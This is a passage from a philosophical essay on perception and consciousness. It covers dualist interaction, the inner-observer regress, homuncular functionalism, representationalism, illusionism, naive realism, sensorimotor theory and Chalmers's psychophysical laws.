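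If the brain merely causes an experience in the mind, there is no inner reading to explain and no regress. But one can then ask why a particular movement in the brain causes the look of red. This is almost the question Levine put to physicalists, with "causes" in place of "is". Descartes says we must suppose the soul to be "of such a nature" that different kinds of movement give it sensations of different colours, but this does not explain why the soul responds that way.

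In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes says that God could have made the same brain movement present something else to the mind, and that the actual arrangement is the one that best preserves the body. This reasonably explains why an injured foot causes a pain that seems to be in the foot, since the pain makes us look after it. It explains colour less well. Ben, to whom tomatoes look green and lettuces red, would pick ripe tomatoes as well as Ann does, so concern for their bodies gives God no reason to prefer her experiences to his.

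Ben's case is also harder for dualists to rule out than for physicalists. Most physicalists can say that someone with Ann's brain must have Ann's experiences, even if we can imagine otherwise. For a substance dualist, the brain and the soul are separate, so only the laws that connect them could make Ben's case impossible. Adding a soul therefore does not narrow the explanatory gap, but moves it to the point where the brain affects the mind.

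### Where explanation may stop

Dualists can reply that every explanation eventually relies on something unexplained, and that the link between a brain state and the look of red may be a basic fact, like the value of the gravitational constant. Closer To Truth notes that neither Popper nor Eccles claimed to explain why experiences feel the way they do.

This is a fair answer to anyone who demands an explanation for everything, but it does not help a theory on which the mind reads the brain. Such a theory would explain one act of perceiving by another and leave the second unexplained. On a theory that the brain causes experience, the explanation ends with a law instead. This theory explains how a tomato can affect the mind without an inner reader, but not why the effect is the look of red.

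Some laws are also better places to end an explanation than others. The law of gravity is a short formula that covers all bodies, but if a dualist needed a separate law for every colour and smell, the theory would be little more than a list. Descartes does better, because he makes the sensation of light depend on the force of the movements and colour on their manner, and these two rules cover a great many experiences. Rules of this kind could explain why one light looks brighter than another, but not why a movement of a certain kind causes red at all.

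In The New York Review of Books in 1979, a reviewer of Popper and Eccles's book defended interactionism by arguing that it leads to fruitful research, even if we never know exactly how mind and brain interact. One example was that stimulating different parts of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can make someone feel enraged, elated or very hungry. But a physicalist could run the same experiment and expect the same result, so its success gives no reason to prefer dualism.

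Physicalists may also say that explanation ends somewhere, but for them it ends with an identity. If seeing red is a brain process, no law has to connect the two, and Papineau would add that identities need no explanation. Dualists have a different advantage, because Levine's objection to brute facts about brains applies only to materialists.

A physicalist who accepts as a basic fact that pain is a brain process therefore cannot reject dualism merely because its laws are unexplained. A better objection is that positing a soul adds to what exists without making it any clearer why red looks the way it does. A dualist can answer that the arguments from Mary and zombies show that physicalism is false, so something has to be added. But even if those arguments succeed, they show only that experience is not physical, not that it belongs to a separate thing.

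### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul that only thinks can make the body move. She thought one thing moves another by pushing it or through the qualities and shape of its own surface. Pushing requires contact, and she could not see how something immaterial could touch anything. Having a surface requires extension, and Descartes had denied that the soul is extended.

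Her first letter was about voluntary action. In June she also asked about the body's effects on the soul, which perception requires. She found it hard to understand how vapours could take away a soul's ability to reason if the soul could exist without the body and had nothing in common with it.

Descartes answered that we understand the union of soul and body through a basic notion of its own, and go wrong if we picture it as one body pushing another. He compared the soul's action on the body to heaviness, which many people thought of as a quality that moves a stone downwards without touching its surface. Since he did not believe heaviness was such a quality, his comparison shows at most that people can conceive of something acting this way. Elisabeth replied that she would find it easier to believe the soul was material and extended than that an immaterial thing could move a body or be moved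 by one. In July she granted that the senses show that the soul moves the body, but said they do not show how.

Her assumption that causes act by contact is much less persuasive today. In Newton's theory, the sun attracts the earth across empty space. Hume argued that even when one billiard ball strikes another, we observe only that one kind of event regularly follows another. If causation requires only a regular connection, a brain could cause experiences in a soul. But every living person has a brain, so a dualist still has to explain why each brain affects one particular soul.

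### The pairing problem

In his paper "Lonely Souls" (2001), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim imagines that two guns fire at the same moment and two people die. We can tell which gun killed which person by tracing the bullets, or more generally from how far away each gun was and where it was pointing. Kim argues that nothing similar could connect a cause with its effect if one of them were a soul outside space.

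Suppose twin sisters look at identical tomatoes at the same instant, their brains enter exactly the same state, and each sister's soul has an experience of red. If the law is only that this brain state causes such an experience in a soul, each brain might just as well have affected the other sister's soul. Distance can't determine the pairing, because neither soul is nearer to one brain than to the other. Kim thinks that a soul belongs to a body only by directly affecting it and being affected by it, so it would be circular for the dualist to say that each brain affects the soul that belongs to it. Property dualists don't face this problem, because they take the experience to be a property of the brain or the person.

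John Foster, a dualist who discussed the problem before Kim, proposed laws that apply to particular minds and brains. One law would link the states of one sister's brain to experiences in her mind, and another would do the same for her twin. His proposal is coherent, but laws of nature normally apply to everything of a certain kind, and Foster would need at least one new law for every person.

Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn replied to Kim in 2011 that no further fact has to determine which cause goes with which effect. It may be a basic fact that this brain caused that experience. Their reply is reasonable, because Kim assumes that causal relations must rest on relations of some other kind, such as distance, and a dualist need not accept this. But the dualist then leaves unexplained both why a brain state causes the look of red and why it does so in this mind.

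One could instead give minds a location. Kim objects that two souls might then be in the same place, and location would not tell them apart. If souls excluded each other from the space they occupied, as material things do, he doubts we would have a reason to call them immaterial. Smythies would accept much of this, since he describes sensations as extended and made of a kind of matter. He says every point in the brain touches the higher-dimensional space around it, so a mechanism in that space could collect information from the brain next to it. But his Self has no extension. He places it in the head of the body as a person feels it, which he regards as mental. Location can therefore pair the Self with its sensations only if an unextended thing can have a location.

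William Hasker holds that the brain produces the mind, which suggests that each mind is paired with the brain that produced it. This view fits the effects of injuries and drugs on experience better than the view that a soul could exist without a body. Kim could still ask what makes it true that one twin's brain produced her own mind and not her sister's. Hasker compares the mind to a magnetic field, and we can tell which magnet produces a field because the field surrounds it. If minds are similarly located around brains, the pairing problem has an answer. But such a mind would take up space, so Hasker could not distinguish it from matter as Descartes did, by saying that only matter is extended.

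## Physicalist accounts without an inner observer

Physicalists avoid the problem of how a brain affects a soul, but they still have to explain how a person can see a tomato if nothing inside the person looks at a picture of it. Some break seeing down into steps so simple that a machine could perform them. Others hold that an experience consists in representing the world, or that its phenomenal character is an illusion. Still others hold that seeing extends beyond the brain, either to the tomato itself or to the ways the perceiver can move around it.

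### Many simple workers

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes a passage he wrote in 1978 about how a programmer might design a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer divides the task among subsystems that evaluate, remember and discriminate, as if each were a little clerk. Each clerk's task is then divided among several less clever clerks, until those at the bottom need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

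Philosophers call this approach homuncular functionalism. *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes how William Lycan applied it to face recognition. A "viewpoint locator" determines whether the face is in profile, an "analyser" encodes its features, and a "librarian" compares the code with stored ones and finds a name. The analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that records each square as 0 or 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which uses light-sensitive chemicals. Lycan made up the details, but they show how the series of inner workers could end.

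Lycan's workers each do a different and simpler job than the one they help to explain, whereas each perceiver in the inner-perceiver regress does the same job as the one before. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* lists three conditions on this kind of explanation: the jobs must be different, they must be simpler, and the division must continue until the remaining jobs require no intelligence.

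Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, explains why the homunculi's jobs have to become simpler. If surgeons found a clever little man in someone's head, looking at images from the retina, this would explain how that person was seeing a page at that moment, but not what seeing is, because the little man would be seeing too. Similarly, an animal might digest its food with the help of a parasite, but explaining what digestion is requires explaining how both hosts and parasites get energy from food.

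Figdor argues that the parts of a mind don't need to be simple. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody finds this explanation empty. She thinks scientists can safely attribute the same ability to a whole and its parts if they have an independent way of describing it, such as the equations for rotation. Psychologists now have some equations like this, including a model of learning intended for groups of neurons as well as animals. This is a good argument about learning, but nobody has a similar equation for how red looks to someone.

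### Finding an edge

A small example shows how a visual task can break down into mechanical steps. Suppose the task is to find the direction of a tomato's edge against a dark table, in an image of five rows and five columns. All five rows are the same:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rise from the square to the left | – | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
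| Mark (1 if the rise is at least 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is to subtract each square's brightness from that of the square to its right and mark the places where the brightness rises sharply. This leaves a column of five marks.

The second step is to check whether the marks line up. Each square has four units, one for each of four directions: horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals. A unit adds the marks in three neighbouring squares along its direction, with its own square in the middle, and its output is

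y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.5, and y = 0 otherwise.

For the vertical unit in the centre of the image, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it fires. The vertical units above and below it fire too, but those at the top and bottom of the column don't, because each has only two marks within reach. No horizontal or diagonal unit fires, because none has more than one mark within reach.

The last step is to count. Three vertical units have fired and no others, so the edge is vertical.

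*Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* (Li, Todo and Tang, 2022) describes a system built from units with this threshold of 2.5. It detects lines of lit squares rather than edges, so it doesn't need the subtraction, and an image of 32 by 32 squares requires 4,096 units. The system was highly accurate on a set of 45,788 simple images. For an image of a square, its horizontal and vertical counts were equal, and people can't say whether a square points horizontally or vertically either.

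None of these steps involves an observer looking at the image. A unit adds three numbers and either fires or doesn't, and an electronic circuit or a nerve cell could do the same. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who reported in 1959 that some cells in a cat's cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, suggested similar wiring for those cells. The brain's method is probably less tidy. *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells* cites evidence that cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus already have mild preferences for certain angles, which would not require an inner observer either.

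Johnson objects that Lycan confuses dividing a job into smaller jobs with dividing a thing into physical parts. A "carrier of hereditary information" does not contain a piece of DNA as one of its parts, because it is the DNA under another description. The "librarian" may likewise be one way of describing what many cells do, rather than a distinct part of the brain. This is a fair warning against expecting to find Lycan's workers in the brain, but the regress ends as long as some physical process performs the simplest jobs.

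By 2008 Dennett regretted having compared the workers to a committee. He had come to think that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, unlike the components of a computer, which receive all the power they need. He thought a neuron was no more conscious than a yeast cell, so this view doesn't bring back the inner observer.

### The Cartesian theatre

Someone could accept all this and still suppose that the brain delivers its finished results to one central place, where they become conscious. In 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne attacked this idea, which they called the Cartesian theatre, after Descartes's account of the pineal gland. They use "Cartesian materialism" for the view that such a place exists even though there is no soul.

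They point out that nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests a single place where all its information comes together. A central observer would also have to recognise colours and shapes that other parts of the brain had already recognised, and this second recognition would then need explaining. In their alternative, the "multiple drafts" model, the brain has to detect each feature only once. The result can then affect speech, memory or movement without first being presented to a central observer.

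The model also affects how we should think about the timing of experience. People press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner for a sound than for a light, because the brain takes longer to process signals from the eyes. Sound takes about that long to travel ten metres, so people respond equally quickly to a flash and a bang that occur together ten metres away. Equal response times don't establish that the two enter consciousness together, because the button press is only one possible point at which to compare them. If the flash reaches one part of the brain first and the bang reaches another part first, anyone asking which enters consciousness first has to say which part counts.

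In an illusion called colour phi, an experimenter flashes a red spot and then, very soon afterwards, a green spot a short distance away. People report a single spot that moves and turns green about halfway. Yet the brain can't have produced the change to green before it registered the green spot. Richard Rorty's 1991 review of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* in the London Review of Books describes two explanations. In the "Stalinesque" explanation, the brain delays the experience until it has inserted the false movement. In the "Orwellian" one, the person is briefly conscious of two separate spots, and the brain then replaces the memory with a false one. Dennett argued that no possible evidence could favour either explanation, and concluded that there is no real difference between them.

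That conclusion is open to doubt. Anyone who thinks experience is more than function will say that one of the explanations is true even if nobody can find out which. But the case against the theatre can rest on the anatomical objection and the threat of a regress, which don't depend on that conclusion.

### Could the workers feel nothing?

Functional decomposition stops the regress, but it is much less clear that it closes the explanatory gap. Block argued that a system could have the right organisation and no experience, using the example of the population of China and a similar one of a body controlled by little men in its head. In a passage reprinted in *The China Brain*, he calls this the Absent Qualia Argument. "Qualia" is a common word for the felt qualities of experience.

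In *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Lycan (2009) imagines a patient, Henrietta, with a virus that is destroying her nervous system. Surgeons replace her neurons a few at a time with tiny devices that do the same job, until no neurons are left. Throughout, she describes her inner life as vividly as ever. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot have experiences must say that she lost hers at some point without noticing. Lycan argues that the burden of proof is on people who say this, but doesn't claim to have proved them wrong.

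In a comment on the paper, the philosopher Douglas Long replies that behaviour expresses feelings because it arises from the needs of a living creature. Engineers could make a robot act as if it were in pain without its behaviour expressing any pain. Long finds Henrietta's case harder, because she might keep her human needs as long as she kept her living organs. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block now argues that consciousness may require the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. Henrietta's devices would perform the computations without those processes.

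Even if Lycan is right about Henrietta, her story shows only that experience accompanies a certain organisation. Chalmers, who is not a physicalist, reached the same conclusion with his imaginary switch between neurons and silicon. Neither story explains why any experience should accompany that organisation. Closer To Truth's *Lycan’s Homuncular Functionalism* says that Lycan accepts the explanatory gap but attributes it to nobody being able to put experiences into words. That may be part of the problem. But we can state the question about Ann and Ben, who have the same signal for the tomato but see it differently, without describing how it looks to either of them. Breaking down the mechanism that detects the signal into threshold units does not answer that question.

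### Experience as representation

The Brains Blog's *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?* reports that Lycan gives a functional account of what it is like to have an experience, but treats the experience's qualities, such as the red of a tomato, as part of what it represents. This view of qualities is called representationalism. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye developed it in the 1990s, and Jackson later adopted it when he changed his mind about Mary.

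Pautz (2024), in *Perception and illusion*, summarises the account he associates with Dretske and Tye. On this account, colours are properties that objects had before there were any animals to see them. Brains came to represent these properties by detecting them, as a thermometer represents temperature. A tomato looks red to someone because that person's visual state represents it as red.

Like functional decomposition, this view stops the regress by denying that a person has to perceive an inner item for it to be useful. *A Theory of Sentience* (Clark, 2000) draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars to make the related point that a sensation of a red apple is not itself red. The apple looks red because the sensation has some other property, which Clark writes as red*. A neuroscientist therefore has no reason to expect anything red in the brain, and there need not be an inner red thing for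 anyone to look at.

Kok (2026), in *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy*, uses "representationalism" in a quite different sense, for the theory that mental representations mediate our perception of the world, so that we don't encounter it directly. If that means that we perceive the representations, the regress returns, whereas Dretske and Tye hold that we perceive the tomato.

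On this theory, red looks different from green because the two experiences represent different properties, and a physicist can describe how those properties differ. Pautz objects that experiences often fail to match the physical properties they are supposed to represent. For example, when researchers gradually lengthen the delay before the voice starts in a spoken consonant, people suddenly hear "ta" instead of "da". The colours people see form a circle, although the wavelengths of light form a line. Some pairs of mirror-image molecules smell alike, while others smell different.

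A defender of Dretske and Tye can reply that brains detect more complicated properties, such as having a delay above a certain length. That property does begin suddenly as the delay increases. But the listener's brain makes this length important rather than a slightly different one, so the explanation of the experience still depends on the brain.

Pautz prefers a different version, on which brains have an innate capacity to represent colours that nothing in the world has, so tomatoes only seem red. He admits it is a mystery why a given brain state represents one colour and not another, and says we have to live with it. Levine raised the same question about apples and cucumbers. Pautz's version also suits physicalists less well, because he regards colours as qualities that cannot be reduced to anything physical.

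### When experience and content seem to come apart

If the phenomenal character of an experience is what it represents, two experiences can't differ in character without representing something different. Some cases seem to break this rule. A purple flower looks different at midday and at dusk, even though it seems to have the same colour at both times. A grid of dots can look like columns and then like rows, although none of the dots has moved.

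Pautz thinks representationalists can deal with both. They might say that the first experience of the flower represents it as in bright light and the second as in dim light. The philosopher Umrao Sethi objects that people would then learn about the nature of light just by looking at flowers, when this took scientists centuries. Pautz answers that someone can see the difference in illumination without knowing what it consists of. In the case of the dots, the experiences represent different groupings, even though any arrangement that fits one of them also fits the other.

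These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test. Whenever two experiences differ, a representationalist can look for some difference in what the experiences represent. If the only reason to believe in that representational difference is that the experiences differ, it cannot explain why they do.

Hallucination is easier for representationalists to accommodate, since a state can represent something that isn't there. Pautz discusses Buddy Burmester, who has Charles Bonnet syndrome, which causes vivid hallucinations. Burmester once hallucinated a purple flower with an irregular outline and later drew it. Sethi argues that he could learn what that shape and colour are like only if something with that shape and colour was present in his experience. No such flower was in the room, so she concludes that he was aware of a non-physical sense datum. Pautz replies that he could learn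 this if a purple flower merely seemed to be there. Sense data also raise awkward questions, such as how many petals the flower has in a blurry, dreamlike hallucination. Representations avoid such questions because they can leave the number of petals unspecified.

But Pautz also describes a puzzle that he has not solved. It seems impossible for anything to look both round and square, even in a hallucination. Sethi's view explains this because it holds that something really has whatever shape a hallucination presents, and nothing can be both round and square. Representations can combine the two shapes, as the phrase "a round square" does, so a representationalist needs to explain why people cannot hallucinate one. The explanation might be some feature of how human brains represent shapes, but then other creatures could presumably see round squares, which Pautz finds very hard to believe.

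### An orange in the brain

In the same exchange, the philosopher Brian Cutter, who favours representationalism, asks Pautz why sense data couldn't be physical. According to the neural sense-datum view, when someone hallucinates an orange moving to the right, something round and orange really does move to the right, and it is a pattern of activity in that person's brain. The same is true when the person sees a real orange. Pautz calls this view a Cartesian theatre "taken very literally".

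The view stops the regress after one step, as other sense-datum theories do. Pautz suggests that the person's direct awareness of the neural pattern might be a causal process connecting the two. That would make the awareness less mysterious than a soul's, but defenders would have to say what the person is, apart from the brain that contains the pattern.

The obvious objection is that a surgeon who opens the skull sees no little orange. Cutter has an answer to this. Physics suggests that the world may be very unlike how it looks, and if so, a surgeon's view of grey tissue is no better a guide to what the brain is really like than anyone else's view of anything. Pautz takes this answer seriously and offers three other arguments:

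1. The roundness and movement in the experience are properties that things outside the brain could have, if space is as Newton described it. A neural property is not of that kind.
2. Objects look less definite as they move towards the edge of vision. A representation can easily be less precise, but the neural sense-datum theorist has to say either that the pattern itself is indefinite or that the person is only vaguely aware of it.
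3. Anything that is as similar as possible to a colour is another colour, so no series of tiny steps leads from red to the sound of middle C. But a series of tiny changes could turn the neural pattern for red into the pattern for middle C. So red isn't a neural pattern.

Pautz also uses the third argument against the claim that colours are ways of reflecting light, since one can imagine the particles that an object reflects gradually changing into something quite different. If the argument works, it therefore also counts against Dretske and Tye.

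Papineau suggested to Pautz that a physicalist could start from the premise that red and middle C are neural patterns and conclude that a path of tiny steps must connect them, however surprising that is. Pautz finds the principle about colours more certain than any theory of the brain. A physicalist can also question whether the two halves of the argument use the same measure of similarity. The principle is plausible when it concerns how similar things look, but the tiny steps between neural patterns are changes in the firing of cells, and some of them might greatly change how things look or remove the experience altogether. The physicalist would then have to explain why a small change in firing sometimes has such a large effect, so this reply weakens the argument but does not close the explanatory gap.

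### Phenomenal character as an illusion

Pautz says that redness is an illusion because no tomato has it, but he doesn't doubt that people have experiences of red. Illusionists such as Dennett and Keith Frankish go further and hold that experiences themselves lack the phenomenal character they seem to have. They think that when people attend to their own experiences, they misjudge complicated physical states as having simple felt qualities. SelfAwarePatterns' *Illusionism and functionalism* (2024) says such qualities are supposed to be ineffable (nobody can describe them), private (nobody else can observe them) and intrinsic (they don't consist in relations to anything else).

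Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, illustrates how such a mistake might arise. A man learns that his bank account is overdrawn and concludes that the bank is storing a strange substance called "anti-cash" in a container with his name on it. He wonders how the bank keeps it away from ordinary cash, and whether there could be "zombanks" that only seem to store either. Instead of answers to these questions, he needs to learn that a statement of his balance describes what the bank is disposed to do, such as how much it will charge him, and not the contents of a box.

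Illusionism avoids the regress because it takes the mistake about experience to be a person's tendency to judge and say certain things, which requires no inner observer. It also offers a way to deal with the explanatory gap. If no state has phenomenal character, nobody has to explain why a brain state has one phenomenal character rather than another. The meta-problem of why people believe that some states have phenomenal character remains.

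### Who has the illusion?

Illusionists can accept many people's first reaction, that an illusion has to appear to someone, because they don't deny that people exist. When colour phi makes a spot seem to change colour, the illusion appears to the whole person, who then reports a moving spot. This doesn't require a smaller observer inside the person to be fooled first.

A better form of the objection starts from ordinary illusions. When a straight stick looks bent in water, the stick isn't bent, but the person does have the experience of seeing it as bent. An illusion of experience would seem to need an experience of its own. If it seems to someone that they are in agony, the objection goes, then they are suffering, whatever turns out to be happening in their brain.

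Dennett replies, in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books, that "There seems to be phenomenology" but that it doesn't follow that there is any. By "seems", he means that people are inclined to judge that there is. Ryle anticipated the dispute in *The Concept of Mind*. According to Dennett, Ryle expected defenders of the inner world to argue that its objects can't be myths because we can observe them by introspection. That argument assumes that introspection is accurate, which Ryle and Dennett question.

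But an appearance can differ from a judgment. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer to someone who has measured both and judges them equal. An illusionist can answer that the visual system still represents one line as longer even after the person's judgment changes. Introspection might work similarly, so that pain would still seem to have a felt quality even to a committed illusionist.

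This answer makes illusionism consistent and explains why people can't get rid of the illusion by argument. It also commits illusionists to saying that Cal, the imaginary person with normal brain signals and no experience, lacks nothing that belongs to a real person's pain, since Cal would have the same representations and say the same things. Critics such as Nagel and Searle think this denies something more obvious than any theory, and Rorty doubted that argument alone could settle a conflict between such basic intuitions. The Mary and zombie arguments have little force against illusionism, since both assume that phenomenal character exists. But illusionists still have to explain how the brain produces the conviction that it exists, and a person with a toothache may reasonably demand stronger grounds before concluding that it doesn't hurt in the way it seems to.

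### The tomato as part of the experience

Naive realists, by contrast, trust the appearances. William Fish and Harold Langsam defend the view that seeing is a relation between a person and an object. When someone sees a tomato, on their view, the tomato and its colour help make the experience what it is. The brain makes this relation possible but doesn't produce an inner version of the tomato. There is no regress, because the person perceives the tomato without anything that stands for it.

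On this view, the experience has a red character because the tomato is red, which is why neuroscientists don't find the look of red in the brain. But a similar gap then arises between the tomato's physical properties and its colour. A physicist describes the tomato's skin by how much light it reflects at each wavelength, and one can ask why a surface that reflects light in that way has the colour that people see. Pautz says that realists who regard colours as irreducible have to accept this as a mystery, much like his own mystery about the brain. The naive realist also has to explain why the relation between a person and a tomato involves experience when the relation between a camera and a tomato presumably doesn't.

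Hallucination is the main difficulty for naive realism. When Burmester hallucinated his flower, there was no flower for him to be related to. Langsam answers that a hallucination and a case of seeing can involve the same brain state and still be different kinds of event, just as a person can be in the same bodily state whether standing next to a friend or alone. This shows that the naive realist's account of seeing can survive, but it does not explain the hallucination.

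Fish proposes that hallucinations have no phenomenal character. People cannot tell them from seeing because they have the same effects on what people believe and do. This is surprising in the case of Burmester, who could afterwards draw the outline of the flower he had hallucinated. Fish can reply that the hallucination gave Burmester very detailed beliefs about a flower. But if brain activity can give someone all those beliefs, and the conviction of having seen something purple, without any phenomenal character, an illusionist will ask why anyone should believe that seeing a real flower has phenomenal character.

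Sethi combines the two approaches. She holds that people are directly aware of physical objects when they see accurately, and of non-physical sense data when they hallucinate. On this view, there is a purple flower for Burmester to be aware of, but a physicalist cannot accept non-physical sense data.

### Knowing how things change as one moves

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë also look beyond the brain, but they focus on what perceivers do. Dung describes their sensorimotor theory in *Against the explanatory argument for enactivism*. Moving the body changes what reaches the senses in regular ways. Stepping to one side, for example, can bring a hidden object into view. These regularities differ from one sense to another, so turning the eyes changes what a person sees but not what they smell. According to the theory, perceiving is using a practical grasp of these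 regularities while exploring the world.

O'Regan and Noë's theory avoids an inner reader only if the perceiver's grasp of how the view changes with each eye movement is practical. Figdor mentions Fodor's deliberately silly explanation of how people tie their shoes, in which a little man in the head looks up the instructions in a book. If a little man had to look up how the view changes, the regress would begin again. O'Regan and Noë mean a skill, more like a cyclist's ability to balance, and cells whose connections change with practice could supply it.

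Proponents of the sensorimotor theory claim that it explains part of what neuroscience leaves unexplained. In 2003, Susan Hurley and Alva Noë distinguished between absolute and comparative explanatory gaps. The absolute gap is the hard problem of why there is any experience at all. The comparative gaps concern why a physical process goes with one experience and not another, either between senses (why an experience is visual and not auditory) or within one sense (why something looks yellow and not purple). The sensorimotor theory addresses only the comparative gaps.

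Its best evidence comes from devices that Paul Bach-y-Rita developed for blind people. A camera controls a pad that presses patterns onto the user's skin. After some practice, users report that objects loom towards them, and they experience some typically visual illusions. This happens only if users control the camera themselves. When they do, the signals from the skin depend on their movements in some of the ways that signals from the eyes normally do. O'Regan and Noë conclude that this dependence makes the experience visual.

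Dung accepts all this for the sake of argument but denies that it gives the theory an advantage. If "the physical basis of experience" means only the physical details, adding a body and a camera to a list of neurons explains nothing, because the list still doesn't include skills or regularities. If the theory may describe the basis in more abstract terms, so may a theory about the brain alone. Global neuronal workspace theory, for example, could explain that an experience is of yellow because the active neurons detect yellow, and conscious because the brain broadcasts their signal widely.

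The dilemma seems right about the absolute gap, but the sensorimotor theory helps explain how the senses differ from one another. Nearby objects hide more distant ones, which is part of what makes sight different from smell and is not obvious from the firing of neurons in V1. The theory is weaker on colours. It can describe how the light from a red surface changes as someone tilts it, but Ann and Ben would notice exactly the same changes. The theory therefore implies that they can't see the tomato differently, but it doesn't explain why that pattern of change should look the way it does to Ann and not the way it does to Ben.

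### Flashes without light

Stimulating the brain directly can also produce visual experiences. In the 1960s, Brindley, who proposed the linking hypothesis about indistinguishable signals, and the surgeon Walpole Lewin placed electrodes over the visual cortex of a woman who had gone blind. When they switched on a single electrode, she usually saw a tiny spot of white light at a fixed place in her visual field. When she voluntarily moved her eyes, the spot moved with them.

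There was no light for her to be related to, so a naive realist has to treat the flash as a hallucination. Fish's account is easier to accept for a small white spot than for a detailed flower, because she has less to describe. But he must still say that her report of a flash expresses a belief and not an experience with phenomenal character.

The flash is a more direct test of the sensorimotor theory. The woman did not have to explore anything to see it, and unlike a lamp, it did not stay in place when she moved her eyes. Yet she experienced it as light rather than as a sound or a touch. O'Regan and Noë could reply that she had learned to see before she lost her sight, and that the current set off activity she had long associated with visible things. If so, her earlier movements explain how her cortex came to support visual experience, but they were not part of her experience of the flash,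 for which brain activity at that moment seems to have been enough.

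## Accounts that treat experience as fundamental

Chalmers thinks that if nobody can derive the look of a tomato from physics, scientists should treat experience as basic and search for laws that connect it with physical processes. Nineteenth-century physicists did something similar with electromagnetic fields. They could not explain electricity and magnetism with the properties in Newton's mechanics, so James Clerk Maxwell and others added these fields to the basic contents of the world.

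Chalmers calls this version of property dualism "naturalistic" because the psychophysical laws would supplement the laws of physics without interfering with them. The psychophysical laws would not explain why experience exists at all. He answers that physics doesn't explain why matter exists either, and that nobody considers this a flaw in theories of matter.

### Chalmers's three principles

The principle of structural coherence links experience to what Chalmers calls awareness, meaning information directly available for controlling behaviour, including speech. He holds that such information accompanies every experience, and that the relations among experiences match relations within the information. If a tomato appears to the left of a lettuce, the brain has information that places it there. If one emotion feels more intense than another, it has a greater effect on later processing. Chalmers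 suggests that studying how bats process information might even help us understand, indirectly, something of what it is like to be a bat.

Structural coherence concerns only relations, so Ann, to whom tomatoes look red, and Ben, to whom they look green, both satisfy it. The principle of organizational invariance, which Chalmers inferred from his imaginary switch between neurons and silicon, is the stronger claim that the same fine-grained organisation always brings the same experiences. It implies that Ann and Ben cannot both exist, but it doesn't settle whether everyone with their brain signals sees tomatoes as Ann does or as Ben does.

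Chalmers thinks neither principle is basic, because awareness and organisation are too high-level to appear in a fundamental law. His candidate for a basic law is about information. An information space is a set of possible states that differ from one another in definite ways, and a physical system embodies one when the differences among its states affect what happens next. In the toy model of colour vision, the signals +0.4, 0 and −0.4 form an information space because they have different effects on what Ann says and does. The looks of red, grey and green form a space with the same relations among its states. Chalmers suggests that the two are a single space with a physical aspect and a phenomenal one.

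This would explain why the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness. But Chalmers leaves open which information has a phenomenal aspect. If all of it does, even a thermostat might have a very simple experience. He finds this less absurd than it sounds, since basic properties are usually widespread. Still, he admits that the proposal is "more of an idea than a theory". The proposal also gives no reason to expect Ann's experiences rather than Ben's, because both fit the same three-state space. A full set of laws would have to specify which quality goes with which state.

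On Chalmers's view, these laws link a brain process to the experience that occurs with it. Ann sees the tomato by having the experience, and nothing inside her looks at the brain process or at the experience. In Popper and Eccles's theory, by contrast, the mind had to read the cortex to learn about the tomato. A property dualist could restart the regress by adding that people see tomatoes by observing their own experiences, but the laws don't require this.

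DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, suggest that even Chalmers's enlarged inventory may be incomplete. The inventory can include the fact that Ann is seeing red, which holds for everyone. They think reality may also contain a fact that holds only from Ann's standpoint, which she expresses by saying "I am seeing red". Most philosophers would reply that her sentence is just another way of expressing the impersonal fact, as in the case of John in Amsterdam. That reply seems reasonable, but physicalists say much the same about what Mary learns, so a property dualist who relies on it here needs to explain why it fails for Mary.

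### The causal argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dualism met a crisis in the nineteenth century as scientists came to believe that the world is "closed under physics", so that everything that happens follows from physical laws. Philosophers now call this causal closure. It leads to an argument against non-physical experience:

1. Every physical effect, such as Ann's saying "red", has a sufficient physical cause or, where chance plays a part, physical causes that fix its probability.
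2. Ann's experience of red is not physical.
3. Her saying "red" does not have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough without the other.
4. So her experience does not cause her to say "red".

The third step rules out cases like two marksmen shooting a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Such coincidences happen, but it would be odd if one happened every time someone described what they saw. A dualist who accepted these repeated coincidences would still have to admit that Ann's experience was redundant, since she would have said "red" without it. Most physicalists find the conclusion incredible and infer that the experience must be physical.

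Interactionists reject the first step. Nobody has traced all the causes of anything a person has said, so causal closure is an inference from the success of physics elsewhere rather than an observation about the brain. Quantum mechanics may also leave room for consciousness to affect matter. A particle's wave function usually allows several outcomes, but a measurement finds only one, and on some interpretations the wave function then "collapses". DeBrota and List note that Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have recently revived John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner's idea that consciousness triggers the collapse.

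If that were true, experience would affect the physical world at a point where physicists disagree about what happens. But in standard quantum mechanics, the wave function fixes the probability of each outcome, so an experience that only triggered the collapse would not make Ann more likely to say "red" than "green". To do that, it would have to change the probabilities, as Eccles thought the mind did at synapses, which would conflict with the standard theory.

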